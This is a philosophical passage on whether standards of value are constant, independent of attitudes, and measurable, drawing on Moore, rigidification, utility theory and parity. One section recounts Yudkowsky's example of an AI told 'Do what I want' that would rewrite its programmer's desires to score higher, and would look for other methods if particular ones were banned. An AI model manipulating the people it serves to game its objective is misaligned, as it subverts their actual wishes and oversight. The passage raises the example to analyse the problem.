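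The standard he has in mind is constant in one respect, since a toothache next year will hurt as much as the same toothache tonight. But it measures feelings, so a standard can stay the same while people's viewpoints change and still be a standard for something mental. Calling a standard "unchanging" therefore tells us little unless we specify which changes must leave it unaffected.

### Moore on value that cannot vary

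In *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (1922), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that people who insist that goodness is objective usually also want it not to vary with circumstances. If "better" just meant "better fitted to survive", which of two types was better would be an objective matter, independent of anyone's feelings. But Moore thought that those who object to subjectivism would object just as strongly to this theory, and for the same reason: the type that was better under one set of conditions would be worse under another. Thick fur, for example, helps an animal in an ice age and harms it in a hot one.

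According to Moore, these people really want goodness to be intrinsic. A kind of value is intrinsic if a thing's intrinsic nature alone determines whether the thing has it and to what degree. It follows that one and the same thing cannot have such value at one time and lack it at another, and that anything exactly like a thing that has it must have it to the same degree.

Much of the paper is about how strong this "must" is. Moore meant that an exact duplicate of a thing would have the same value even in a universe with different laws of nature. A patch of colour exactly like a given yellow patch would be yellow in any universe, and he thought goodness and beauty were like yellowness in this way. If the "must" meant only that no two exactly similar things ever differ in value, any kind of value would pass the test if everything that had it happened to be unique. It is also not enough for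 the laws of nature to rule out a difference. For all Moore knew, such laws might ensure that anything exactly like a beautiful object gives everyone who sees it a certain feeling, and that would not make beauty intrinsic. He admitted that he did not know what kind of necessity he had in mind, since he could not derive it from any law of logic.

Moore thought goodness was a different kind of property from yellowness. A complete description of a yellow thing would have to mention that it was yellow, but could leave out its value. He could explain the difference only vaguely, by saying that properties like yellowness describe a thing's nature and its value does not, even though its value depends only on that nature.

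He also did not require everything in ethics to be intrinsic. The same act can be right on one occasion and wrong on another, but he thought rightness stands in a fixed relation to a kind of value that is intrinsic. Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, illustrates how verdicts can vary under a fixed standard. Teasing that is harmless to a thick-skinned person would be cruel to someone more sensitive. Nobody regards this as relativism, because the same rule against cruelty applies to both people.

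### Value that comes from history

Moore's test seems too strict for some of the things people value for their own sake. In 1998, Shelly Kagan gave the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. An exact replica would write just as well, but it would lack the value that many people think the original has. If they are right, the pen's history gives it final value, meaning value for its own sake and not for what it leads to. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen made the same point in 2000 with a dress that had belonged to Princess Diana.

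In 1983, Christine Korsgaard explained how a thing can be valuable as an end even though its value depends on something else. She separated two distinctions that philosophers had run together, one between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means, and the other between things that have value in themselves and things that get it from another source. Beautiful china, for example, might be worth having for its own sake, but only if somebody can take pleasure in it.

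A defender of Moore can reply that the value belongs to the fact that this pen was used to free people, not to the pen itself. A replica was not used to free anyone. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this reverses the explanation. If it is good that a dress of Diana's still exists, that is because the dress is valuable, and people who care about it want to preserve the dress, not a fact. Their account seems truer to how people treat relics, although a sceptic could say relics have no value beyond the feelings they produce.

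A realist doesn't need to settle this. The standard might be that instruments of great liberations are worth preserving, which could hold in every time and place, so the pen's value does not show that the standard changes. A constant standard would then require that things alike in *all* relevant respects, including their history, have the same value.

This revision makes constancy easier to achieve, and even trivial if people's approval of a thing counts as a relevant respect. "Whatever a community approves of is good in that community" is a constant principle, and Protagoras could have accepted it. When realists and subjectivists argue about whether the standard of value changes, they are asking whether the same things, with the same causes and effects, would still be good if people's attitudes towards them were different.

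### The metre and the kilogram

A standard can be set by a particular object or by a physical phenomenon, and the metre has been defined both ways. In 1889 an international conference adopted a platinum-iridium bar, kept near Paris, as the standard of length. A metre was the distance between two lines engraved on the bar when at the temperature of melting ice. In 1960 scientists redefined the metre by the wavelength of light from krypton atoms, and since 1983 it has been the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second.

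The kilogram depended on an object for much longer. It was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder, also adopted in 1889, which had a set of official copies. When metrologists compared them around 1946 and again around 1990, they found that most of the copies had become heavier relative to the original, by roughly 50 micrograms over the century. The natural explanation was that the original had lost mass or had gained less than its copies, but because the original was one kilogram by definition, the official description had to be that the copies had gained. Since 20 May 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value for the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, so metrologists now have to measure the cylinder's mass as they would any other object's.

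If a community's current approval defines what is good, that approval is like the old kilogram. When its members come to approve of cockfighting, cockfighting becomes good by their standard, and the standard itself could not be said to have drifted. A realist thinks value is more like the new kilogram, so a community's approval can itself be checked against the standard.

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a puzzle about such definitions in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He wrote that one can say neither that the standard metre bar is one metre long nor that it is not, and he thought this reflected only the bar's special role in measuring. Saul Kripke disagreed in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures given in 1970. He argued that someone who says "one metre is the length of this stick now" is using the stick to pick out a length, and that "one metre" goes on referring to that length whatever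 happens to the stick. This makes "one metre" a rigid designator, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* defines as a term that designates the same object in every possible world where that object exists, and never designates anything else. The stick is one metre long, but it need not have been, because it would have been longer if someone had heated it.

Kripke's description does not fit the old kilogram, because metrologists kept applying the definition to the cylinder as it was at each later date, rather than fixing the unit by what the cylinder weighed in 1889 and letting the cylinder drift away from it. Subjectivists have the same two options. They can let attitudes define value continuously, or they can use people's current attitudes to fix a standard that stays the same if the attitudes change.

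The analogy with measurement also fails in other ways. People who measure in feet do not disagree with people who measure in metres, because one unit can be converted into the other, but no conversion could reconcile someone who thinks cockfighting is bad with someone who thinks it is good. A unit of length also gives nobody a reason to do anything. A carpenter uses the metre to carry out a plan, whereas a standard of value is supposed to bear on which plans are worth having. And although the speed of light is a fact of nature, scientists chose the figure of 299,792,458 metres per second so that the new metre would match the old one. The analogy shows what a constant standard would be like, but it gives no reason to think that nature contains anything on which a standard of value could be based.

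### Standards fixed by actual attitudes

A rigidified standard is one that people's actual attitudes fix and that then applies unchanged to situations where attitudes differ. Suppose everyone in Ashby disapproves of cockfighting, everyone in Barrow approves of it, and speakers in each village judge cockfights by a standard fixed by their own village's attitudes.

| | A cockfight in Ashby | A cockfight in Barrow |
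|---|---|---|
| Judged by a speaker from Ashby | bad | bad |
| Judged by a speaker from Barrow | good | good |

The verdict stays the same along each row. Ashby's speakers condemn cockfighting in Barrow too, and they can add that it would have been bad in Ashby even if they had all grown up loving it. But the verdict changes down each column, because it depends on who is speaking. If the standard were instead the attitudes of the village where the fight takes place, both speakers would call the fight in Ashby bad and the fight in Barrow good. On a realist standard, all four verdicts could be true only if they were the same.

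Rigidification reveals a gap in Moore's argument. He thought that no subjective kind of value could be intrinsic, because an exact duplicate of a thing that pleases me might lack that value in a universe without me, or in one whose laws gave spectators different feelings. But suppose a thing has a certain property just when the people of Ashby, as they actually are, would disapprove of anything exactly like it. A duplicate in another universe also has this property, whoever lives there and whatever they feel. If the villagers respond only to a thing's intrinsic nature, the property passes Moore's test, even though it is plainly a matter of attitudes.

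Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, argues that theories with rigidified standards are a form of objectivism. Suppose that the relevant people, as they actually are, disapprove of all and only those acts that fail to maximise happiness. On a rigidified theory, an act is wrong in any possible situation if and only if it fails to maximise happiness, whatever the people in that situation feel about it. Vallentyne infers that wrongness simply is the failure to maximise happiness. People's disapproval picks out this attribute, just as drinking from rivers helped people pick out H2O, which would still be water if nobody drank it.

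The inference depends on treating two attributes as identical if nothing could have one without the other. Vallentyne acknowledges that this is a stipulation and that attributes can be distinguished more finely. If we distinguish them more finely, we can still ask whether acts that fail to maximise happiness are wrong because people disapprove of them, and a subjectivist will answer yes. Even if we accept the identity, it gives realists little of what they want, because in Barrow the word "wrong" would refer to a different attribute, and speakers in both villages could be saying something true.

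Vallentyne notes that if the standard depends on the speaker, "wrong" would behave like "I" or "here", which refer to different things when different people say them. He suggests that later speakers might all defer to the attitudes of whoever first used the word, much as Kripke thinks later uses of a name defer to an original naming. That would remove the variation, but it is hard to see why the first users' attitudes should have any authority over anyone now.

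Other philosophers define realism so that it includes such theories. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, calls a property "flexible" if, in any possible situation, having it depends on how the people *in that situation* are disposed to respond, and he counts every other property as real. Being funny seems flexible. If everyone's sense of humour changed completely, few of us would insist that *The Simpsons* was still funny but that nobody could see it. López de Sa argues that goodness is flexible too. McDowell, in a reply to him, argues for reading some of these theories as realist. A defender of objective values can imagine a world in which people lack the capacities needed to recognise goodness, and consistently hold that goodness exists there. On that reading, mentioning people as they actually are specifies who can detect value and leaves open what makes things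 valuable. But a subjectivist who thinks that people's responses do make things valuable can use the same wording, so we cannot use flexibility to distinguish realism from subjectivism in the sense used here.

David Lewis considered rigidifying the reference to our dispositions in his theory of value, so that only what we are *actually* disposed to value counts. This was meant to answer the worry that seasickness and petty sleaze would have been values if we had been disposed to value them above all else. But in a remark quoted by Koons, Lewis said that the trick appeared to do more to "hinder the expression of our worry" than to remove it. If we had been disposed to value seasickness, we could have used the word "value" just as we do now, fixing its reference by our own dispositions. We would then have said "Seasickness is a value", and we would have been right.

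In his 1989 symposium with colleagues, Michael Smith makes a similar complaint about people who dislike even the versions of themselves who would not have cared about justice. Those other selves would be equally entitled to dislike them in return. Koons adds that the device does not help settle whose attitudes should fix the standard. A supporter of animal rights and a contented meat-eater might imagine the slaughter of an animal equally well and still respond differently, because each person's dispositions already reflect their moral beliefs. To say which set of dispositions is correct, a subjectivist would have to rely on the moral truths that the dispositions were supposed to explain.

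Lewis also denied that values could differ from what we are disposed to value. He thought that people ignore this supposed possibility when they ask what is valuable, and that his theory explains why, since it implies that there is no such possibility. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, doubts that people do ignore it. Someone can care a great deal about keeping their surroundings spotless and yet doubt that this has great value. Lewis had anticipated such cases and asked for a detailed story in which something specific is a value although we are not disposed to value it. Svavarsdóttir thinks that theology can provide one, such as the story that sin has left human beings unable to care about what matters most, however clearly they picture it. The story may be false, but many people have understood and believed it, so the ordinary meaning of "value" probably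 doesn't rule it out. She concludes that Lewis's theory might do better as a proposal to reform the concept.

### A measure that rewards changing people's desires

Whether a standard follows people's attitudes as they change or holds them fixed matters in practice to anyone who builds a machine to do what people want. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), the American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a programmer who gives a powerful AI the goal "Do what I want". The AI scores each outcome by how strongly the programmer desires something in that outcome and how much of it there is. At the start, the programmer weakly desires X, which is hard to obtain, while Y is easy to make. The middle column gives Yudkowsky's four scores, and the last column shows what they would be if the measure kept to the original desire for X.

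| Outcome | Scored by the desire in that outcome | Scored by the original desire |
|---|---|---|
| Weak desire for X, 20 units of X | 20 | 20 |
| Strong desire for Y, 20 units of X | 0 | 20 |
| Weak desire for X, 30 units of Y | 0 | 0 |
| Strong desire for Y, 30 units of Y | 60 | 0 |

The numbers in the middle column fit a formula that gives each unit of the thing desired one point if the desire is weak and two if it is strong. By that measure, giving the programmer what he wants is worth 20, while making him want Y and then producing plenty of it is worth 60. The AI will therefore change his desires. Yudkowsky suggests that Y might be something as pointless as iron atoms, which are very stable. By the measure in the last column, the same plan is worth nothing.

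Yudkowsky argues that the obvious fixes would not solve the problem. Suppose an outcome scored one point if the programmer got what he wanted and none otherwise, however strongly he wanted it. If the AI had a 70 per cent chance of obtaining X and a 99 per cent chance of obtaining Y, it would still do better by making him want Y. If the designers forbade the AI to change him at all, it could not talk to him, because conversation changes people. If they prohibited particular methods, the AI would have a motive to look for others.

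Yudkowsky argues that people do not judge the future this way themselves. Few of us would welcome an offer to make us crave something cheap and then supply it. He compares two calculators. When someone enters 2 + 3, one calculator works out the sum. The other works out what it will display, so whatever it displays is correct. If "right" meant "what I will decide to do", people would be like the second calculator and could never decide wrongly. Yudkowsky thinks that they are like the first, and that "right" stands for a fixed question, something like "What will save my friends? How can we all have more fun?", with perhaps a thousand further clauses that nobody can write out in full. He therefore rejects a summary of his view offered by the philosopher Toby Ord, that "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed.

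A question can be fixed even if people don't yet know its answer. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky says that the question includes the arguments that would sway a person who heard them, so people can regard their present values as an approximation to better ones. This allows values to improve, which some philosophers think is impossible without a fixed standard. It also brings his theory closer to the idealising subjectivism that he had rejected in Ord's summary, because what would sway a person is a fact about that person's dispositions. His theory still differs in that he holds the starting point fixed. On his view, if someone were drugged so that bad arguments persuaded them, this would not change what is right.

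His account therefore resembles a rigidified standard and shares the weakness that Lewis identified. The sum of 2 and 3 does not depend on anyone's attitudes, and perhaps the answer to "What will save my friends?" does not either. But if minds of another kind had grown up asking a different question, they would have found true answers to it, and the account does not show that they should have asked ours instead.

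### Constancy, independence and authority

A standard of value could be unchanging, independent of people's attitudes (stance-independent), and able to give everyone a reason to comply, but lacking one of these properties doesn't imply lacking another. Under an unchanging standard, the same things must remain good when people's attitudes towards them, or the circumstances around them, change in ways that should make no difference. Realism differs from subjectivism in holding that the standard is stance-independent. Fitness to survive is a stance-independent standard, but it isn't unchanging. Ashby's rigidified standard stays the same across situations even though it depends on attitudes.

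A standard has authority over everyone only if every person has reason to care about it, whatever they want. A standard can apply to everyone without having this authority. Philippa Foot made the point with etiquette, as Smith explains in his part of the symposium. Etiquette requires people to answer a third-person letter in the third person, even if they have no interest in being polite, but nobody thinks it is irrational to ignore the rule. The metre has even less authority, although its present definition is constant and independent of our attitudes.

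| Theory | Constant? | Stance-independent? | Authority over everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivism | No | No | No |
| Lewis's theory, rigidified | Across situations, but not across speakers | No | No, unless everyone shares the same dispositions |
| Firth's ideal observer | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Smith's theory | Yes, if rational agents would agree | Disputed | Yes, if rational agents would agree |
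| "Better" as "fitter to survive" | No | Yes | No |
| Yudkowsky's fixed question | Across situations, but not across different kinds of mind | Disputed | No |
| Moore's intrinsic value | Yes | Yes, if he is right that it is not subjective | Needs a further argument |

Sharon Street's constructivism is hard to place in the last column. On her view, everyone has reason to care about the standard that comes from their own values, but no single standard need have authority over everybody. Railton instead keeps one moral standard for everyone, even though it may give Knave no reason to comply.

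Smith's theory is the most ambitious on the subjectivist side because it could provide both constancy and authority, but it depends on an agreement among rational agents that nobody has shown to exist. Moore's theory does not need any agreement. But even if something would be good in every possible universe, it does not follow that Knave has any reason to pursue it, and a realist who thinks he does has to argue for that separately.

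## Whether value can be measured on a scale

Socrates' art of measurement would show people how large each pleasure is, and Moore thought that things have intrinsic value to a greater or lesser degree. Both assumed that value comes in amounts, which a constant standard need not provide. Such a standard might place friendship above wealth in every time and place without there being any answer to how much better friendship is. That question makes sense only if differences in value have sizes, and realists and subjectivists each need to explain where those sizes would come from.

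### Orders, gaps and multiples

Mineralogists rate hardness on the Mohs scale by seeing which minerals scratch which. The scale is ordinal, meaning that its numbers give only the order. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but 8, 20 and 21 would fit the scratch tests equally well. The numbers therefore don't show that the difference in hardness between topaz and corundum equals the difference between corundum and diamond.

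Celsius is an interval scale, on which comparisons of differences also make sense. A rise from 10 to 30 degrees is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 20. This is also true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 degrees and 18. But a day at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as a day at 10, since the same days are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Mass has a ratio scale, so a six-kilogram cat is twice as heavy as a three-kilogram cat, even if we weigh them in pounds.

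| Scale | Changes to the numbers that lose nothing | What it makes meaningful | What it leaves meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | "X is better than Y" | "X beats Y by more than Y beats Z" |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number, adding any number | "X beats Y by twice as much as Y beats Z" | "X is twice as good as Y" |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | "X is twice as good as Y" | "X has a value of 6", with no unit |

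Nebel (2023) points out in *Ethics without numbers* that choosing a zero does not turn an interval scale into a ratio scale. Zero on the Celsius scale is physically significant because it is the freezing point of water, but 20 degrees is only twice as far above freezing as 10, not twice as hot. Similarly, if we assign zero to a life that is only just worth living, we can say that one life is twice as far above that level as another, but not that it is twice as good.

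Nebel also warns against confusing value with the numbers that represent it. If the degree to which a holiday is good for you were literally a number, it would have to be greater than, less than or equal to your height.

### How preferences yield numbers

A subjectivist can get an interval scale from one person's preferences. Suppose Ines prefers a week in the mountains to a week by the sea, and a week by the sea to a week at home. This ranking doesn't show how far apart the options are. To find out, we offer her either the sea for certain or a gamble between the mountains and home, and vary the odds until she doesn't mind which she gets. Suppose that happens when the gamble has a 70 per cent chance of the mountains and a 30 per cent chance of home. If we assign 1 to the mountains and 0 to home, the sea gets the gamble's average value, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

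The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. If we multiply all three utilities by 5 and add 10, we get 15, 13.5 and 10, and the gamble's average still equals B's utility, now 13.5. The step from B up to A is three-sevenths of the step from C up to B on both scales (0.3 to 0.7, and 1.5 to 3.5). But A's number is about 1.43 times B's on the first scale and only 1.11 times B's on the second. If we had subtracted 0.4 from the original numbers instead, A would have 0.6 and B 0.3, and A would look twice as good. Ines's preferences are the same on all three scales, so calling A "twice as good" as B doesn't describe them.

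In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that this method works for anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions. A common version has four:

- **Completeness:** of any two options, gambles included, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as attractive to them as B.
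- **Independence:** someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble that might yield A to an otherwise identical gamble that might yield B.

A person who meets these conditions always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility, and only the zero and the unit of the utilities are arbitrary. But someone who would not accept even the smallest risk of death for a better holiday violates continuity, and someone who cannot decide between two careers may violate completeness. Subjectivists who think a person's good depends on idealised preferences would have to show those preferences meet the conditions.

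### Whether the numbers measure how good things are

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1951 that utilities like Ines's do not measure how good outcomes are for a person. If he is right, we cannot conclude that the sea is seven-tenths of the way from home to the mountains in how good it would be for her. He said that we could just as well square all the utilities and say that people maximise the average of the square roots. Ines's numbers would then be 1 for the mountains, 0.49 for the sea and 0 for home. The step from home to the sea would be slightly smaller than the step from the sea to the mountains, whereas on the original scale it is more than twice as large. Arrow concluded that von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale is a convenient way to describe choices under risk but "has nothing to do with welfare considerations".

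Broome argues in *Lessons from economics* that someone who rejects Arrow's conclusion has to assume that utility measures how good things are for a person, so that one unit of good for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of two units or none. He calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, and finds it unattractive because risk to a person's good might itself be bad for that person. He thinks many economists accepted it only because they used the word "utility" both for a person's good and for a number that represents preferences.

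Broome also describes a better reason for accepting it. Ines would rather have the sea for certain than an even chance of the mountains or home. The gamble could turn out better or worse than the sea, and the possible loss evidently counts for more with her than the possible gain. If one amount of good is larger than another exactly when it counts for more in such decisions, then the loss is larger than the gain. Broome thinks this argument is weak on its own, because Ines might simply dislike risk.

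A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 supports the argument. Broome states it in terms of what is better, rather than what people prefer. Suppose that what is better for each person and what is better overall both meet the conditions for utility, that an option is better overall if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and that two options are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone. It follows that we can represent overall goodness by adding up people's utilities. The same utilities determine how gains and losses count within one life and how they count between lives, which makes it more plausible that they measure a person's good. Still, someone who thinks that benefits matter more when they go to worse-off people can accept the theorem and deny that utility measures well-being, though they need another account of what an amount of well-being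 is.

### Comparing one person with another

Each person's utility scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, and we cannot work out how to convert one person's unit into another's from the choices each makes between their own holidays. Suppose Omar ranks the three holidays as Ines does but cares less for the sea, so that his utilities are 1, 0.2 and 0. If only one of them can go to the sea and the other must stay at home, Ines seems to gain more from going, 0.7 against Omar's 0.2. But 1,000, 200 and 0 would represent Omar's preferences equally well, and on that scale he would seem to gain far more than Ines.

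Scoring everyone's best option 1 and their worst 0 would treat someone who barely cares where they go as having as much at stake as someone who has saved for years to see the mountains. Working out what Ines and Omar would prefer if they were well informed would not help either, since each would still have a separate scale.

Broome observes that economists typically believe value derives only from people's preferences, and that this is partly why some of them deny that we can compare different people's well-being. Harsanyi thought we could. To compare his own benefit from a new car with a friend's benefit from a sailboat, he would imagine having taken up sailing and acquired the friend's skill. People may well make such comparisons this way in practice. But the exchange rate between the two benefits would then reflect either Harsanyi's tastes or his friend's, depending on whose tastes he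 used to weigh the imagined sailing against the car.

Subjectivists can appeal to the strength of people's desires as well as to their choices. Nebel notes that it seems to make sense to say that one person wants to keep her job more than another wants chocolate rather than vanilla ice cream. If we can compare the strengths of desires like these, we can compare gains and losses between people, even if we cannot say who is better off overall. Subjectivists must then explain what the strength of a desire consists in, since choices between gambles do not reveal it.

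The problem becomes more serious for subjectivists who want one ranking for a whole community. Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet four modest-looking requirements at once. The rule must work for every possible set of rankings, follow unanimous preferences, compare two options only by how people rank those two, and let no single person dictate the result. Amartya Sen influentially argued that this happens because rankings alone contain too little information.

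Nebel argues that a rule can avoid dictatorship without comparing people. For example, it could set a special level on each person's scale and favour whichever option puts more people above their own levels. This doesn't require comparing one person with another, just as we can note that one object is below the boiling point of water and another is above a kilogram without comparing the first object's temperature with the second's mass. Nebel allows that the position of these levels might be a brute fact about which outcomes are better. A realist can accept that, but a subjectivist has to find attitudes that set the levels.

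### Goodness without preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem depends only on the form of a relation, so the relation need not be preference. *Goodness is reducible to betterness* (Broome, 1993) proposes applying utility theory to the relation "is better than". *The Coherence of Good* (1991), a chapter of Broome's book *Weighing Goods*, argues that what is better for each person and what is better overall both meet the theory's conditions. A realist who agrees could say that a week by the sea is exactly as good for Ines as the 70–30 gamble, whatever she prefers, and get the same three numbers. The realist also faces Arrow's objection, because a utility for betterness might reflect the badness of risk as well as how good the outcomes are.

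Realists can also try to compare differences in value directly, without gambles. This works only if the differences behave like distances along a line. For example, if A is at least as far above B as D is above E, and B is at least as far above C as E is above F, then A must be at least as far above C as D is above F. *Three Conceptions of the Measurement of Value* argues that this is a plausible model for intrinsic value, and that measuring value through gambles suits only some kinds of extrinsic value, such as instrumental value.

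A ratio scale would require a way of adding value. We can add lengths by laying rods end to end, and philosophers often write as if we could add well-being too. *The Sum of Well-Being* (Nebel 2023) quotes Derek Parfit's comparison of the well-being in a huge population to the milk in a vast heap of bottles that each contain a single drop. We can pour the drops together, but it is not obvious what would count as combining two people's well-being. One proposal is that the sum of two lives' values is the value of living one life and then the other. Nebel finds that every such proposal he considers commits us to highly controversial claims about what is good.

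Broome thinks that goodness has no zero over and above facts about what is better than what. Width has a zero, since "an electron has no width" means more than that nothing is narrower. But Broome doesn't think we can simply assign zero value even to an empty life, one with nothing good or bad in it, because we can still ask whether it would have been better if a person who was unconscious from birth to death had never lived. If it would have been, the empty life was bad, and its value was not zero in the sense that matters.

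Even if the numbers are arbitrary, what they represent might not be. Nebel describes one view on which a degree of goodness is the class of all things that are equally good, so degrees are defined by comparisons. He prefers the view that degrees of goodness are properties that exist independently of the things that have them. The choice matters to whether we can say that everyone could have been better off by the same amount in every possible outcome, with all comparisons between those outcomes unchanged. A realist who regards degrees as independent properties can say this is possible, even if nobody could detect the difference. Nebel sees no contradiction in this, though he grants that a theory without undetectable facts is preferable if other things are equal. A subjectivist who derives value from preferences over gambles has to say it is impossible, because the preferences would be the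 same.

A more modest realist doesn't have to claim that value comes in quantities. *Better-Making Properties and the Objectivity of Value Disagreement* (Rast 2024) defends a "light" realism on which objective properties make comparisons true. For example, one knife is better than another because it is sharper. Rast doubts that values such as friendship come in numerical degrees, and suggests that they may allow only ordinal comparisons. This is compatible with realism, because an ordinal scale can rank things by facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, as the Mohs scale does when it ranks minerals by which scratches which.

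### Two careers and a thousand dollars

Even an ordinal scale assumes that, of any two things, one is better or they are equally good. The small-improvement argument challenges this assumption. Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher, neither of which seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's pay makes the legal career better than it was. If the two original careers were equally good, the improved legal career would also be better than the philosophical one, but it doesn't seem to be. So neither of the original careers is better than the other, and they are not equally good.

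If this is right, we can't represent the careers' value by giving each one a single number, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. The problem is not limited to realism. Ronald de Sousa introduced the argument in terms of preference and indifference, and if your preferences are like this, they fail the completeness condition.

One reply is that one career *is* better, or they are equal, and you just can't tell which. Chang answers with a case in which ignorance is less plausible. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to believe that one of the drinks tastes better to you but you could never find out which. This is convincing about tastes, but a realist about careers could still think that people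 don't know how careers compare in value, since nobody has the authority about that that they have about their own tastes.

Many philosophers conclude that the careers are incomparable. Chang thinks instead that they are "on a par", a fourth way for things to compare, alongside better, worse and equally good. Her argument uses a chain of small changes, in which Michelangelo becomes slightly less creative at each step until we reach Talentlessi, a sculptor so bad that he is clearly less creative than Mozart. We can do the same with the careers by cutting the lawyer's pay $1,000 at a time until the legal career is plainly worse than the philosophical one, which makes the two comparable. Chang finds it incredible that one small change could make comparable things incomparable, so the careers must remain comparable as we restore the pay step by step to its original level. Since neither is better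 and they are not equally good, they are on a par.

This resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Broome thinks that hard comparisons are vague in a similar way, so that it is neither true nor false that one career is better. Chang replies that not every argument of this form is fallacious, and that these cases are not merely vague. *Parity and Comparability* objects that the chain begs the question. Chang allows that small changes can make things incomparable when the considerations cannot be traded off against each other. She therefore needs to assume that pay and intellectual interest can be traded off, which someone who thinks the careers are incomparable is likely to deny. The small-improvement argument is more secure than the case for parity, and it is enough on its own to cast doubt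 on a single numerical scale.

### A mind-independent standard with gaps

Chang's exception shows how a stance-independent standard could leave some pairs unranked. Suppose that one state of affairs is better than another if and only if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off, and that this is true whatever anyone thinks or feels about it. Suppose also that each person's well-being has its own scale, but that one person's well-being is not comparable with another's.

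| State | First person's well-being | Second person's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 9 |
| Q | 9 | 10 |
| R | 10 | 10 |

R is better than both P and Q, but neither P nor Q is better than the other. They are not equally good either, because raising the first person's well-being in Q from 9 to 9.5 would improve Q without making it better than P. Even an omniscient observer could not rank P and Q, because no ranking of them would exist. This standard may not be correct, but a realist could accept it without contradiction. Realism therefore does not entail a complete ordering of outcomes, let alone a definite distance in value between every two of them.

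Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, deny that betterness could have such gaps. They argue that the logic of comparative words, such as "taller" and "better", requires that of any two things to which the word applies, one has more of the quality or they have it equally. Logicians call one claim "stronger" than another when it entails the other and not vice versa, which leaves many pairs unranked. Dorr and colleagues regard this as a technical usage and not a genuine comparative, and they would presumably say the same about "better" in the example above. One of their arguments uses the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. It follows that if two things are incomparable, either both are good or neither is. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2024) responds to the arguments based on this principle and defends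 the possibility of incomparable values.

If Dorr and colleagues are right, the logic of "better" ensures that any two options can be compared, for subjectivists as well as realists. In a companion paper, *Consequences of Comparability*, they conclude that all agents, even irrational ones, have complete preferences, though they acknowledge that this may seem absurd. Completeness would give any two options places in an order, but it would not determine how far apart they are.

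## Would cruelty be good if everyone approved of it?

A standard of value need not rank everything, but it should at least count cruelty as bad. Critics of subjectivism think it cannot guarantee even this, because if attitudes make things good, different attitudes could have made cruelty good. They argue as follows:

1. If attitudes make things good, then cruelty would have been good if everyone had approved of it.
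2. Cruelty would not have been good even if everyone had approved of it.
3. Therefore, attitudes do not make things good.

Erdur (2016) observes in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Realism* that many moral philosophers believe in an independent moral reality because they want to avoid the conclusion that slavery and genocide would have been right if we had approved of them.

The argument is valid, so subjectivists have to reject one of the premises. The first is plainly true of theories that rely on everyone's actual attitudes. For theories that rely on idealised attitudes, we have to suppose instead that people would approve of cruelty even if they were fully informed and consistent. This is harder to imagine but doesn't seem impossible, since a torturer may know exactly what his victims feel and enjoy torturing them for that reason. A subjectivist could count only sympathetic judges as ideal,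 but if the reason is that sympathy is good, the theory relies on a value it was supposed to explain.

Socrates' question to Euthyphro leads to a related objection, that subjectivism makes value arbitrary. If acts are pious only because the gods love them, the gods cannot have loved them for their piety, and could just as easily have loved cruelty. Likewise, if cruelty is bad only because we disapprove of it, we seem to have had no reason to disapprove.

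Subjectivists can answer that our disapproval of cruelty is not arbitrary, since we disapprove of it because it hurts people. Berker's *Quasi-Dependence* (2020) distinguishes two uses of "because". The word can introduce what makes something so, as in "That banner is red because it is crimson", or the basis of somebody's attitude, as in "She dislikes him because he's an inveterate liar". Socrates' question uses it in both ways. The first use is at issue when we ask whether cruelty is wrong because we disapprove of it, and the second when we ask whether we disapprove of it because it is wrong. A subjectivist can therefore say that our disapproval makes cruelty wrong, and that our disapproval is based on the victims' pain. But other people could have based approval on the same pain, and cruelty would then apparently have been good, so the original objection still needs an answer.

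### The spinach joke and two other tests

In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch offers three tests that support the second premise. One starts with a joke he borrows from Christine Korsgaard. A child who hates spinach says he is glad he hates it, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. According to Enoch, this is funny because the child's only reason not to eat spinach is that he dislikes it, so if he liked it, he would have no reason to avoid it.

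Now suppose a woman is glad she wasn't born in the Middle Ages, because she would have believed that the earth was at the centre of the universe, and it isn't. Nobody laughs, because the earth's position doesn't depend on her beliefs. Suppose next that a man is glad he grew up in the late twentieth century, because in the eighteenth he would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. Enoch finds this about as unfunny as the remark about astronomy, and concludes that we don't think of slavery's wrongness the way we think of the yuckiness of spinach.

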